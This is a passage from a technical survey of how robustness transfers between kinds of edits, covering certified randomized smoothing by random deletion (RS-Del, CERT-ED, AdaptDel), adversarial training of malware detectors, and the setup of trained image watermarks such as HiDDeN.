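None of the artificial errors helped with natural ones. The artificial errors all keep a word's length, whereas about a third of the natural German errors that Belinkov and Bisk examined were omitted letters. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues added random deletions and insertions to the training. They tested on German text with as many natural misspellings as their collection allowed, which affected 39% of the words.

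| Training errors | BLEU | Training errors | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | All four | 23.3 |
| Deletion only | 17.4 | All but deletion | 15.0 |
| Insertion only | 15.0 | All but insertion | 18.8 |
| Swap only | 14.0 | All but swap | 23.1 |
| Substitution only | 12.0 | All but substitution | 20.2 |

The mixture nearly doubled the score and lowered the score on clean text by only 0.7 points. Part of its advantage over the single types may come from quantity, since it altered 40% of the training words and each single type altered 10%. But three types without deletion did worse than deletion alone, so quantity can't explain everything. Karpukhin and colleagues conjecture that deletions and insertions train the network to handle letters that have moved, because they change the distances between letters. Substitution leaves those distances unchanged, and on its own it slightly lowered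 the score.

This is transfer from artificial errors to human ones, but the two overlap because people also leave letters out. Training on random deletions is therefore close to training on the test errors. The same training gave no clear benefit on Reddit posts, whose slang, new words and abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique", are less like random deletions. The French-to-English score rose from 23.6 to 24.1, and the English-to-French score fell from 21.1 to 20.6.

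## Training on random deletions to cover insertions and substitutions

Karpukhin and colleagues' translation systems gained more from random deletions than from any other single kind of training error. A classifier can gain something stronger, a guarantee against insertions and substitutions, even if it saw neither in training. To get this guarantee, it trains on randomly shortened texts and then answers by a vote over many shortened copies of its input. This is the clearest success among attempts to carry protection from one kind of edit to another, but the vote contributes at least as much to it as the training does.

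The method is *RS-Del*, and it works on any sequence of tokens, such as the bytes of a program or the words of a text. Like *Text-CRS*, it is a form of randomized smoothing. Huang and colleagues apply it as follows:

1. In training, delete each token of every example independently with probability p, and train the network on what remains.
2. To classify an input, make 1,000 shortened copies in the same way, run the network on each, and return the answer with the most votes.
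3. To certify that answer, run the network on 4,000 more copies and estimate m, the probability that it gives the winning answer on a random copy. A formula then turns m into a number of edits that cannot change the outcome.

Nobody can compute m exactly, because an input of n tokens has 2ⁿ possible sets of deletions. Step 3 therefore uses a cautious lower estimate, and each certificate holds with 95% probability.

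### Why deletion is enough

Smoothing works when two similar inputs produce nearly the same random copies, because the votes on those copies then can't differ by much. The random alteration does not have to resemble the attack. For example, random deletion can shorten both "a good film" and "a truly good film" to "a film" or "good film". Whenever it removes "truly", the longer phrase produces the same copies as the shorter one, with the same probabilities. Any two sequences that are a few edits apart share a long common subsequence, a list of tokens that appear in both in the same order. Random deletion often reduces both sequences to parts of that list.

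The guarantee follows from counting how often this happens. For a classifier with two possible answers, let m be the share of random copies of an input x on which the network gives a given answer. The vote returns that answer if m is at least 1/2. An attacker changes x into x′, whose share is m′, and the task is to find how far m′ can fall.

Suppose the attacker inserts r tokens. Random deletion removes all r of them with probability pʳ. What is left is then simply a random copy of x, since each original token still had the same chance of disappearing, and the network gives the old answer on a share m of such copies. Even if it is wrong on every other copy,

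$$m' \ge p^r m$$

so the answer holds while mpʳ is at least 1/2.

If the attacker deletes r tokens instead, the same reasoning runs backwards. Random deletion of the original x removes those r tokens with probability pʳ, which leaves a random copy of x′. Any errors on copies of x′ must therefore already appear among the errors on copies of x, scaled down by pʳ:

$$1-m \ge p^r(1-m'), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m' \ge 1-\frac{1-m}{p^r}$$

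The answer holds while 1 − m is no more than half of pʳ.

A substitution is a deletion followed by an insertion. Let z be x without the r tokens that the attacker replaces. Going from x to z takes r deletions, and going from z to x′ takes r insertions, so the two bounds can be applied in turn:

$$m' \ge p^r\Big(1-\frac{1-m}{p^r}\Big) = m-1+p^r$$

With a deletions, b insertions and s substitutions, the same steps give

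$$m' \ge p^{\,b+s}\Big(1-\frac{1-m}{p^{\,a+s}}\Big)$$

For a fixed total number of edits, this bound is lowest when all of them are substitutions. The substitution formula therefore holds for any mixture of edits, so it is a certificate in edit distance. The table shows the formulas' values for p = 0.9.

| Attacker's edits | Answer holds while | Edits survived if m = 0.9 | Edits survived if m = 1 |
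|---|---|---|---|
| r deletions | pʳ ≥ 2(1 − m) | 15 | any number |
| r insertions | pʳ ≥ 1/(2m) | 5 | 6 |
| r edits of any kind | pʳ ≥ 3/2 − m | 4 | 6 |

The insertion and deletion rows in Huang and colleagues' table are swapped relative to these formulas. The table counts the edits needed to turn the altered input back into the original, so its deletion row applies to an attacker who inserts.

Insertions are harder to defend against than deletions here because the attacker chooses the new tokens. An inserted token can cause an error in every copy where it remains, whereas deleting a token only produces shortened texts that were already likely to appear in the vote on the original.

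### What the training adds

The inequalities in the derivation hold for any network, even one never trained on shortened texts, so the extension from deletions to insertions and substitutions comes entirely from the vote.

Training determines m. An ordinary network that sees a few scattered bytes of a program may do little better than guess, and at m = 0.5 every formula in the table gives zero edits. Huang and colleagues note that smoothing generally performs poorly with conventionally trained classifiers, so they train on shortened inputs. Training on deletions makes the network good at classifying fragments, which allows the vote to protect against other edits too.

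Their experiments don't measure the effects of deletion training and the vote separately. That would require testing an ordinary network with the vote and a deletion-trained network without it, but they compare the complete method only with an ordinary network and a rival form of smoothing. Without the vote, deletion training might still help against insertions, but the proof would no longer apply.

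### Malware detection

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MalConv, a neural network that classifies Windows programs as malicious or benign directly from their bytes. Their main dataset, Sleipnir2, has about 70,000 files. The certified radius in the table is the edit distance, in bytes, that the certificate covers.

| Deletion rate p | Accuracy on unedited files | Median certified radius | Radius as share of file |
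|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.9% | none | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 0.002% |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 0.009% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 0.026% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.056% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.227% |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the certified accuracy at 128 bytes was 91%, meaning that the detector classified 91% of the test files correctly with a guarantee that no 128 edits to any of those files would change its classification. Checking this by brute force would require running the detector on more than 10³⁰⁸ altered versions of each file.

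A radius of 128 bytes can matter, even though it is tiny compared with a whole program. The group ran a set of hand-written detection rules, of a kind security companies widely use, on a sample of programs. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes had triggered the rule, so an attacker could avoid most of the matches with a smaller edit than the certificate covers.

A detector can still work after losing 99.5% of a file partly because the 1,000 copies together contain nearly every byte. Huang and colleagues also suggest that the useful signals may survive deletion, either because they occur in many places or because they are overall properties such as file size and the frequency of each byte. They add that detection may simply be easy on these datasets. Accuracy fell further on VTFeed, a larger collection from the live feed of a commercial threat-intelligence service. It dropped from 98.9%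 to 92.1% at a deletion rate of 97%, and to 86.9% at 99%, where the median radius was again 68 bytes.

The deletion rate limits the radius more than the network does. With p = 0.995, even a perfect vote can certify only 138 edits, because beyond that more than half the copies may contain something the attacker wrote. A unanimous vote over 4,000 copies certifies 137 after allowing for sampling error. The median is already 137, so a better network could hardly raise it. Only a higher deletion rate could, but at 99.9% the network makes many more mistakes.

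There is a way round this limit if one kind of error matters more. Malware writers want their programs to look benign, but few people have a reason to do the reverse. The group therefore lowered the share of votes needed to call a file malicious from 50% to 5%, and adjusted the network to keep false alarms at 0.5%. The median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell from 137 to 10 for benign ones. The detector missed about 7% of malware at both thresholds.

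The choice of token also affects what a certificate covers. When the group deleted whole machine instructions instead of single bytes, a deletion rate of 99.5% gave almost the same accuracy, 96.8%, and the same median radius, 137 edits. But each edit could change an entire instruction, which may be several bytes long.

Huang and colleagues compared random deletion with randomized ablation, which overwrites random bytes with a blank marker and votes in the same way. Ablation's certificate covers only substitutions. When both methods hid the same share of bytes, deletion had higher certified accuracy at every radius, even though its certificate also covers insertions and deletions.

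Most of deletion's advantage over ablation probably comes from training. The group proves that deletion gives at least as good a bound when the vote shares are equal, but the two bounds are nearly the same on long files. The network trained on ablated files learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss, perhaps because almost all of its input was blank. Each pass through its training data also took about five times as long, because ablation doesn't shorten the files as deletion does.

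### Attacks larger than the certificate

Huang and colleagues tested whether the method also helps against edits beyond its certified radius by running published attacks on a detector with a deletion rate of 97%, whose certified radius is at most 22 bytes. The table gives the share of malicious files that each attack disguised as benign in at least one of five attempts. A white-box attacker can inspect the network, and a black-box attacker sees only its scores.

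| Attack | Median edit | Sleipnir2, ordinary | Sleipnir2, RS-Del | VTFeed, ordinary | VTFeed, RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change unimportant header fields (black-box) | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Move code to a new section (black-box) | 17.2 KB | 0.8% | 0% | 10.9% | 0% |
| Move code to a new section (white-box) | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Overwrite unused bytes (white-box) | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
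| Append parts of benign files (black-box) | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

The header attack is weak evidence because it rarely worked on the ordinary detector either. Another header attack, with a median edit of 58 bytes, never worked on any detector. The white-box attack that moves code provides better evidence. RS-Del cut its success rate by 17 to 20 percentage points, even though the attack's edits were hundreds of times larger than RS-Del's certificate covers.

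Some of that gain may come from a weaker search for attacks. A vote has no useful gradient, so the group had to rewrite the white-box attacks to follow an average of the network's scores. A different search might find more successful attacks.

The two largest edits gave inconsistent results, and in each case RS-Del did worse than the ordinary detector on one of the datasets. Huang and colleagues suspect that such large edits drown out the malicious signal. This makes particular sense for appended files, because once someone has added two megabytes of harmless material, most random fragments of the program will be harmless too, whichever bytes RS-Del deletes.

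The group also tested RS-Del, without a new search, on files that had already fooled the ordinary detector. Files altered by moving code or overwriting unused bytes fooled RS-Del less than 3% of the time, but files with appended benign material fooled it at least 99.6% of the time. Adversarially trained malware detectors face similar attacks but have no certificate.

### From bytes to words

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended the method to classifiers with more than two answers and applied it to text. With several classes, the winner may have well under half the votes and still be far ahead, so the new certificate compares it with the runner-up. In the worst case, r edits lower the winner's share m₁ by 1 − pʳ and raise the runner-up's share m₂ by the same amount. The answer therefore holds while

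$$m_1-m_2 \ge 2(1-p^r)$$

With p = 0.9 and vote shares of 60% and 10%, this formula guarantees the answer against two edits, while the two-class formula guarantees it against only one. With shares of 90% and 10%, both formulas guarantee it against four. Huang and colleagues show that *Text-CRS* gives no usable guarantee in edit distance for texts longer than two words.

They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on texts with randomly deleted words. Each cell in the last three columns gives accuracy on unedited texts and the median certified radius in words.

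| Task | Average length | Ordinary accuracy | p = 90% | p = 95% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 words | 94.8% | 91.7%, 3 | 87.8%, 3 | 25.1%, 0 |
| Film reviews | 231 words | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2 | 85.6%, 3 | 68.0%, 6 |
| Spam | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.8%, 6 | 97.8%, 10 | 84.2%, 25 |
| Unreliable news | 270 words | 99.2% | 98.3%, 6 | 96.1%, 10 | 86.9%, 19 |
| Satirical news | 385 words | 94.2% | 93.2%, 5 | 92.1%, 8 | 85.8%, 16 |

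A longer text helps because more words remain after deletion. At p = 99%, about two thirds of the shortened copies of a 38-word news item contain no words, and accuracy falls to that of guessing among four topics. But film reviews and spam emails have very different radii despite having nearly the same average length. The verdict of a review can depend on one adjective or a "not", while evidence of spam tends to be spread throughout the message.

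A large radius would be undesirable for reviews. Changing "likes" to "hates" is one edit, and a certificate that covers it requires the classifier to give both sentences the same answer. Synonym lists avoid this problem by limiting which words the attacker may use, but edit distance ignores meaning. The problem is less serious for malware, because covering some altered files that no longer run does the defender little harm.

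Huang and colleagues compared deletion with RanMASK, which replaces random words with a blank marker and certifies robustness only to substitutions. Deletion had better accuracy and larger certificates on four of the five tasks. The exception was news topics, which had the shortest texts and where blanks at least preserve the positions of the remaining words.

The group then attacked all the classifiers directly, using BAE-I to insert words, TextFooler to substitute them, and DeepWordBug to alter letters within them. Both smoothed classifiers hid 90% of the words in each copy. The figures are the share of texts still classified correctly after the attack.

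| Task | Classifier | BAE-I | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Ordinary | 58.5% | 22.1% | 43.5% |
| | Blanks | 79.6% | 48.5% | 47.7% |
| | Deletions | 78.1% | 56.1% | 56.9% |
| Film reviews | Ordinary | 28.1% | 8.0% | 30.0% |
| | Blanks | 81.9% | 53.0% | 45.9% |
| | Deletions | 71.1% | 54.0% | 49.9% |
| Unreliable news | Ordinary | 80.1% | 64.6% | 78.5% |
| | Blanks | 96.4% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
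| | Deletions | 96.6% | 93.9% | 93.3% |

The deletion-trained classifier gained 46 points against word substitution on film reviews and 34 on news topics, although its training included no substituted words. These gains go well beyond the guarantee, which covers two words for a typical review.

The classifier trained on blanks did as well as or better than the deletion-trained one against insertions on the first two tasks, even though it has no certificate for insertions, but this ranking is unreliable because the attacker got fewer attempts against it. The group stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure, and the classifier trained on blanks takes about three times as long per query. On film reviews, most insertion attacks on it ran out of time. Clare, another attack that can insert words, made an average of 8,891 queries to the deletion-trained classifier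 on news topics but only 4,253 to the one trained on blanks.

The time limit also makes both smoothed classifiers look better than they should in comparison with the ordinary one. TextFooler is a fairer test because it takes less time, averaging about three minutes per review on the deletion-trained classifier.

### Deleting more from longer texts

A single deletion rate has to suit both a two-line message and a long article. If it is low enough for the message, the article gets a much smaller certificate than it could have. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate rise with the number of words n:

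$$\psi(n)=\max\Big(p_0,\;1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)$$

Here p₀ is the minimum deletion rate, and k is roughly the number of words that each copy of a long text keeps. For spam emails with p₀ = 90%, k is 22. An email of 1,000 words then has a deletion rate of 97.8%, and a perfect vote would certify 31 edits of any kind, compared with 6 at a 90% rate.

The earlier proof no longer works as it stands. Inserting a word lengthens the text, which changes the deletion rate for every other word, so the original and altered texts produce the same shortened copy with different probabilities. Huang and colleagues deal with this by assuming the worst:

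1. For a given number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, calculate how the probability of a shortened copy changes between the original and the altered text. This depends only on how many words the copy keeps.
2. The vote share m fixes the total probability of the copies that the network classifies correctly, but not which copies they are. Assume they are the ones whose probability falls most.
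3. Add up the probabilities of those copies under the altered text, which gives a lower limit on the new vote share. A similar calculation gives an upper limit for the runner-up.
4. Repeat this for every mixture of r edits, and increase r until the runner-up could win.

This paper counts edits from the original to the altered text, so an insertion is something the attacker added. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length. For each group, it uses the training data to find the value of k that gives the largest certificates without losing too much accuracy.

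Across four tasks, Huang and colleagues report that the adaptive methods raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and lowered accuracy by at most two points, compared with a fixed rate. They also report an increase of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts a median certificate covers. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 words, one more edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more, so this increase corresponds to only about five more word edits.

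The benefit is mainly for long texts. On Yelp reviews, which the classifier rates from one to five stars, AdaptDel raised the mean radius from 0.75 to 0.99 words but slightly lowered the median. Results were mixed for the shorter half of the reviews, and the clear gains came in the longest quarter. Both smoothed versions were also much less accurate than the ordinary network, which got 69.3% of reviews right, compared with 58.6% for the fixed-rate version and 57.0% for AdaptDel.

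### Edits too large for a certificate

No choice of deletion rate will cover an edit that replaces most of the input. For the guarantee to hold, at least half the random copies must contain none of the attacker's tokens. If a copy keeps k tokens on average out of n, then even with a perfect vote the certified radius r satisfies

$$\frac{r}{n} \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{k} \;\approx\; \frac{0.69}{k}$$

The network would have to work from about seven tokens at a time to cover changes to a tenth of the tokens, and from one or two to cover changes to half of them. The spam classifier came closest, with a median radius of 25 words in emails that average 228, but each copy kept only about two words and accuracy fell to 84.2%.

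Summarizing a text changes most of its words, and compressing or re-encoding a program can change nearly every byte. Both make more edits than any classifier can be certified against while remaining useful. Huang and colleagues call certification against attacks that change thousands or millions of bytes an open challenge.

A summary that only drops words is an exception, because the limit for pure deletions is much higher. At p = 0.9, a unanimous vote over 4,000 copies certifies only 6 edits of any kind but about 60 deletions. At p = 0.95, it certifies more than 120 deletions. An email could lose half its words and stay within the certified limit, provided the person shortening it added nothing.

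## Malware detectors faced with a second kind of attack

Because real attacks often make more edits than certificates like RS-Del's cover, researchers also harden malware detectors with adversarial training. They have seldom checked whether this helps against kinds of edits not used in training. Rullo (2026) notes in *Phantomware* that evaluations of hardened detectors have used the same attacks for training and testing. The few studies that changed the attack suggest that adversarial training can protect against an attack that searches the same set of edits in a new way, but gives little or no protection against different edits.

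### Feature changes and working programs

A malware author who edits a program has to keep it working. Adding code and some kinds of rearranging are usually safe, but deleting part of the program may break it. Many detectors take in only features, which are numbers that describe the program, such as a list of ones and zeros that records which system functions it calls. Training a detector against edits takes the least compute when it uses gradients to change those numbers directly, as image researchers do with pixels. But many lists of features match no working program, and one edit to a real program may change several features at once. It is therefore hard to turn a feature change that fools the detector back into a program, which security researchers call the inverse mapping problem.

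A partial remedy is to allow only changes that adding code could produce. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, did this for m yes-or-no features:

$$S(x)=\{\bar x\in\{0,1\}^m : \bar x_j\ge x_j \text{ for every } j\}$$

A feature may change from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0. A program with k of m possible features present therefore has 2^(m−k) versions in this set. For example, a program with one of three possible features has four versions. The rule is approximate because the code that switches on one feature may also switch on others.

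Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, measured how much the gap between features and programs matters. They worked with a component of a commercial antivirus that reads reports of what a program did in an isolated environment, such as the files it opened and the system functions it used. Their edits could add entries in all 13 categories of the report and replace entries in all but one. They ruled out removing entries, which would require rewriting the program.

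The AutoRobust system trains an attacker by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for success), retrains the detector on the reports it altered, and repeats the cycle 15 times. A newly trained attacker then tests the detector. The table compares AutoRobust with ordinary gradient-based training by the share of malware that the attacker disguised as benign.

| Training | Up to 1,000 edits | Up to 2,000 edits |
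|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 73.8% | 80.2% |
| Gradient-based feature changes | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| Feasible edits (AutoRobust) | 0.0% | 1.6% |

An average report has about 1,000 entries, so these limits are generous. Gradient-based training barely helped, although the undefended detector had plenty of room to improve. Results were similar for a second model, which sorts malware into families. With up to 1,000 edits, the attacker succeeded 100% of the time against the undefended model, 99.5% after gradient-based training and 0.0% after AutoRobust.

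AutoRobust trained and tested on the same edits, so its success is direct protection and doesn't show that robustness carries over to other edits. The 0% attack success rate also doesn't guarantee that every attack would fail. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove that a detector withstands a share p of attacks exactly when the best possible attacker succeeds on the remaining 1 − p, but a trained attacker may be weaker than the best possible one. The malware also came from only three families, which may have made the task easier.

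AutoRobust edits the reports too, because running every altered program would have taken about seven years instead of 45 hours. Its advantage over gradient-based training therefore probably comes from choosing changes that working programs could produce, which it can do without building them.

However, rules about valid features may not be enough. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that feature-based training failed to harden a malware classifier against an attack on real programs, even when the training followed such rules. Quadrupling the budget made no noticeable difference. The feature-based searches tended to change either a few features or almost all of them, while the attack on real programs moved in other directions and reached areas that training had not covered.

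### Adding features and removing them

Adding features and removing them are a simple pair of edit families to compare, because neither can produce the other's results. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) trained a detector with a search method from Al-Dujaili and colleagues that only adds features, then tested it against other attacks. The table gives the share of malicious apps that escaped detection.

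| Attack in the test | Undefended | Trained on additions |
|---|---|---|
| Additions, same search as in training | 100% | 7.8% |
| Additions, another gradient-based search | 100% | 27.5% |
| Additions by a generative network | 77.1% | 62.5% |
| Removals | 100% | 100% |
| Additions and removals in turn | 100% | 25.5% |

Training on additions did not protect against removals. It helped a good deal against another attack that searches for additions, but much less against the generative network, which makes far larger changes. Against the undefended detector, that network changed an average of 164 of the 330 features.

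The 25.5% in the last row, for a mixture of the two families, reflects a poor search rather than a robust detector. An attacker who can use both families can choose just to remove features, which worked every time. The test set had only about 50 malicious apps, but the difference between 27.5% and 100% is too large to be chance.

How much this weakness matters depends on whether attackers can remove features. Podschwadt and Takabi think removing features takes far more work than adding them, because the attacker has to find another way to achieve the same malicious effect.

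### Dense and sparse changes

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested whether robustness carries over between two very different attacks, in both directions. Their detector, AdvDA, is designed to handle drift, the gradual change in malware that makes detectors less accurate over time. Every month it retrains on a fixed collection of older files plus 500 newly labelled ones, and learns internal features that look alike for the two groups. It represents each program as an image, and a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, turns the image into features.

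The dense attack is the usual L∞ attack on that image. It can change every pixel by up to 2 or 8 steps out of 255, and the attacker has full access to the network. The sparse attack, MalGuise, adds inert code to the program and changes its control flow without changing what the program does, so it alters the image in only a few places. This attacker sees only the detector's score.

Li and colleagues compared nine versions of the detector. One was undefended, six were trained on dense changes (three methods at two sizes), and two were trained on sparse changes. They built each version for five successive months, 45 models in all. To give every version the same test, they attacked only malware that all nine had detected before the attack. The table shows five of the nine. The attack columns give the share of this malware that escaped detection, averaged over the months and three false-alarm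 rates from 0.5% to 2%. "Old and new" means that training altered both the older malware and the newly labelled malware.

| Training | Dense attack, 8 steps | Sparse attack | Malware detected with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Dense, 2 steps, old and new | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Dense, 8 steps, old and new | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Sparse, new only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
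| Sparse, old and new | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on sparse changes gave no protection against the dense attack. Even when limited to 2 steps, the attack fooled both sparse-trained versions every time, but it fooled the version in the second row only 3.2% of the time. That version failed against most 8-step attacks, so its protection did not extend far even among dense attacks.

The six versions of the detector trained on dense attacks let through between 10.2% and 15.0% of sparse attacks. Their average of 13.3% is slightly worse than the undefended detector's 12.9%.

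The failure against dense attacks is clear, but it has little practical importance, because a program whose image had changed slightly at every pixel would rarely still run. Malware authors can use sparse attacks, so a developer would mainly want dense training to protect against those. The evidence that it doesn't is weaker. The undefended detector already withstood 87% of sparse attacks, and even training directly on them added only 8 to 10 points. If dense training had helped half as much, the gain of 4 or 5 points would have been hard to detect, because the monthly results for the dense-trained versions had standard deviations of 7 to 14 points. The test also used only malware that all nine versions detected before the attack, and these easily recognised programs may have left even less room for improvement. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' gradient-based training had far more room to help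 and also did little, so it is unlikely that the test missed a large gain.

The undefended detector resisted the sparse attack, which fooled MalConv, the byte-reading network, more than 90% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because their ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet photographs, responds to the overall structure of an image and largely ignores small local changes. If so, the choice of network gave more protection against this attack than adversarial training could add.

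Li and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the attack as well as the model. In one sense this is true by definition, and AdvDA is a striking example, with one attack succeeding every time and the other about one time in eight. But they also advise choosing a defence to suit the expected attack, which assumes that training on one family of attacks won't help with another.

The assumption seems right for the two families of attacks that Li and colleagues studied, but it doesn't always hold, since L2 training helps image classifiers against warps and snow. They also never trained a single detector on both families, an approach that worked fairly well for Tramèr and Boneh's image classifiers. Li and colleagues instead propose running two specialised detectors and flagging a file if either classifies it as malicious. They haven't tested this, and it could raise more false alarms than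 either detector alone.

### A new search over familiar edits

An attacker can also be new in a weaker sense if it uses the same edits but chooses among them differently. Training can prepare a detector for this. One explanation is coverage, which is how much of the allowed set S(x) the detector saw in training.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues proposed a measure of coverage in 2018. For a search A, it is

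$$N(A)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|S_A(x)|}{2^{m-k}}\right]$$

where S_A(x) contains the harmful versions of x that the search produces during training. With 22,761 possible features, they could not compute this exactly. They instead counted the distinct malware versions that the detector saw in training and divided by the number of original programs. They trained Windows malware detectors with five searches, all limited to adding features, and tested every detector against every search. The averages below leave out the search that each detector trained on.

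| Search used in training | Versions seen per program | Average evasion, other four searches | Highest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps, random rounding | 4.0 | 13.7% | 35.0% |
| Several features at a time | 3.5 | 34.2% | 68.4% |
| Gradient steps, fixed rounding | 2.6 | 38.8% | 99.2% |
| An earlier method | 1.6 | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| One feature at a time | 1.0 | 97.4% | 99.5% |

The ordinary detector let through 99.7% of malware under four of the searches and 41.7% under the one that changes a single feature at a time. Averaged over unfamiliar searches, the more versions a detector was trained on, the better it did, without exception. This pattern did not hold for the most successful attack, where fixed rounding did much worse than the earlier method despite covering more versions.

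Five detectors are too few to establish coverage as the cause. Four versions per program is also a tiny fraction of those allowed, since a program with 100 features present has 2^22,661 allowed versions. The detector must have generalised from a few examples, so their location probably matters as well as their number. Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores location.

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, provide stronger evidence that varied examples help. Their attacker learns a general policy for choosing edits to Android malware by reinforcement learning. Every edit adds harmless code taken from benign apps. To harden a detector, they repeat these steps for 15 rounds:

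1. Train a new attack policy against the current detector.
2. Collect every successful altered version that the policy produces while it is still learning.
3. Add the distinct ones to the training data and retrain the detector.

A policy tries many different combinations while it is still learning, but tends to repeat what works once it is trained. New examples ran out after about five rounds, so the researchers doubled the length of the policy's training every five rounds.

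They compared this with training on APG, a greedy attack that ranks edits by how much each helps fool the detector. The comparison used seven kinds of detector, two training periods and ten random seeds. Both attackers had full access to the detector. The figures are the average shares of malware that escaped detection.

| Detector trained on | REPLICANT attack | APG attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
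| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

REPLICANT training protected detectors well against APG, an attack not used in that training. In a separate test on undefended detectors, APG succeeded 77.7% of the time even without full access to them, so most of this protection must come from the training. REPLICANT training even worked better against APG than training on APG. About two thirds of that advantage comes from one simple linear detector, on which APG training failed completely. On another detector, HCC, APG still succeeded 51.2% of the time after REPLICANT training.

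McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of REPLICANT's examples, since APG keeps reusing a small group of edits. That is plausible and fits the 2018 results, but the two methods also differ in attacker strength and may differ in the number of examples they supply, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

Both attackers chose from the same set of edits, so the second attack was new only in how it searched that set. REPLICANT therefore doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose attacks made different kinds of change. It fits Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about other searches over the same set.

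McFadden and colleagues also tested new edits directly, by training detectors with half of the available code additions and then giving the attacker the rest in steps. REPLICANT fooled the detectors trained on it 8.7% of the time with the original half and 91.3% of the time with the full set. For detectors trained on APG, its success rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

The edits withheld from training belong to the same family as the training edits, since both add harmless code. Robustness to this family mostly disappeared when the attacker had new pieces of code to add. Defences against word substitution have a similar weakness when the attacker uses an unfamiliar synonym list. Good coverage of a known list of edits is evidently weak evidence of robustness to other edits.

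Updating a detector can also weaken its protection. Against attack policies that stayed fixed for three years, REPLICANT-trained detectors let through 0.1% of malware without updates, but 19.4% with monthly updates on newly labelled apps. Adding new adversarial examples to each update reduced this to 0.6%, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered apps as ordinary updating.

Rullo points out that real malware also changes in ways that no list of behaviour-preserving edits includes, for example when a new version achieves the same goal by a different technique. His system, Phantomware, therefore creates artificial examples in the detector's internal feature space by starting from benign programs and moving in directions typical of malware. These examples don't correspond to real programs, but he reports that training on them improves detection of both new variants and adversarial malware.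 Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' advice to train only on feasible edits may therefore be too strict, even though their gradient-based feature changes had so little effect.

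## Image watermarks trained on a list of distortions

A malware detector has to work with whatever program it receives, but the designers of a watermark also control how the message is embedded in the image. Training can therefore move the message to parts of the image that edits leave intact. This works very well for the distortions (the watermarking term for edits) on the training list, even JPEG, but less well for others. Two methods aimed at unlisted distortions bring modest gains on average, probably largest for distortions that resemble those used in training.

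### Encoder, noise layer and reader

Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, introduced the design that most trained watermarks still follow:

1. An encoder network takes an image and a string of bits and produces a nearly identical image that carries the bits. In the main tests it hides 30 bits in 128 by 128 pixels. It attaches the whole message to every pixel position in its internal features, so it can hide any bit anywhere.
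2. A noise layer distorts the watermarked image. This layer learns nothing and exists only during training.
3. A reader network recovers the bits from the distorted image without access to the original. It averages its features over the whole picture, so it can handle a crop of any size.
4. Another network tries to tell watermarked images from originals, which pushes the encoder to hide its changes better.

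Training adjusts the encoder and the reader together to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L}\lVert M-M'\rVert^2+\lambda_I\,\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert I-I_w\rVert^2+\lambda_G\,G(I_w)\Big]$$

M is the hidden message of L bits, and M′ is the recovered message. I is the original image with n pixel values, I_w is the watermarked image, and G grows as the network in the fourth step gets better at detecting the watermark. Without the last two terms, the encoder could write the message visibly across the image.

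HiDDeN trains its watermark on five distortions. Blur and JPEG compression weaken fine detail. Dropout restores random pixels to their values before watermarking, and cropout does the same to every pixel outside one square. Crop discards everything outside a square.

### Why JPEG needs a stand-in

The encoder learns from the reader's mistakes by way of the noise layer. If I_d is the distorted image and θ the encoder's parameters, the chain rule gives

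$$\frac{\partial L_M}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial L_M}{\partial I_d}\cdot\frac{\partial I_d}{\partial I_w}\cdot\frac{\partial I_w}{\partial\theta}$$

where L_M is the message error. Because JPEG's rounding is flat almost everywhere, the middle factor is zero, and so is the product. The encoder then learns only to leave the image alone. Bistroń and Piotrowski point out that this requirement, more than anything about the networks, decides which distortions can take part in joint training.

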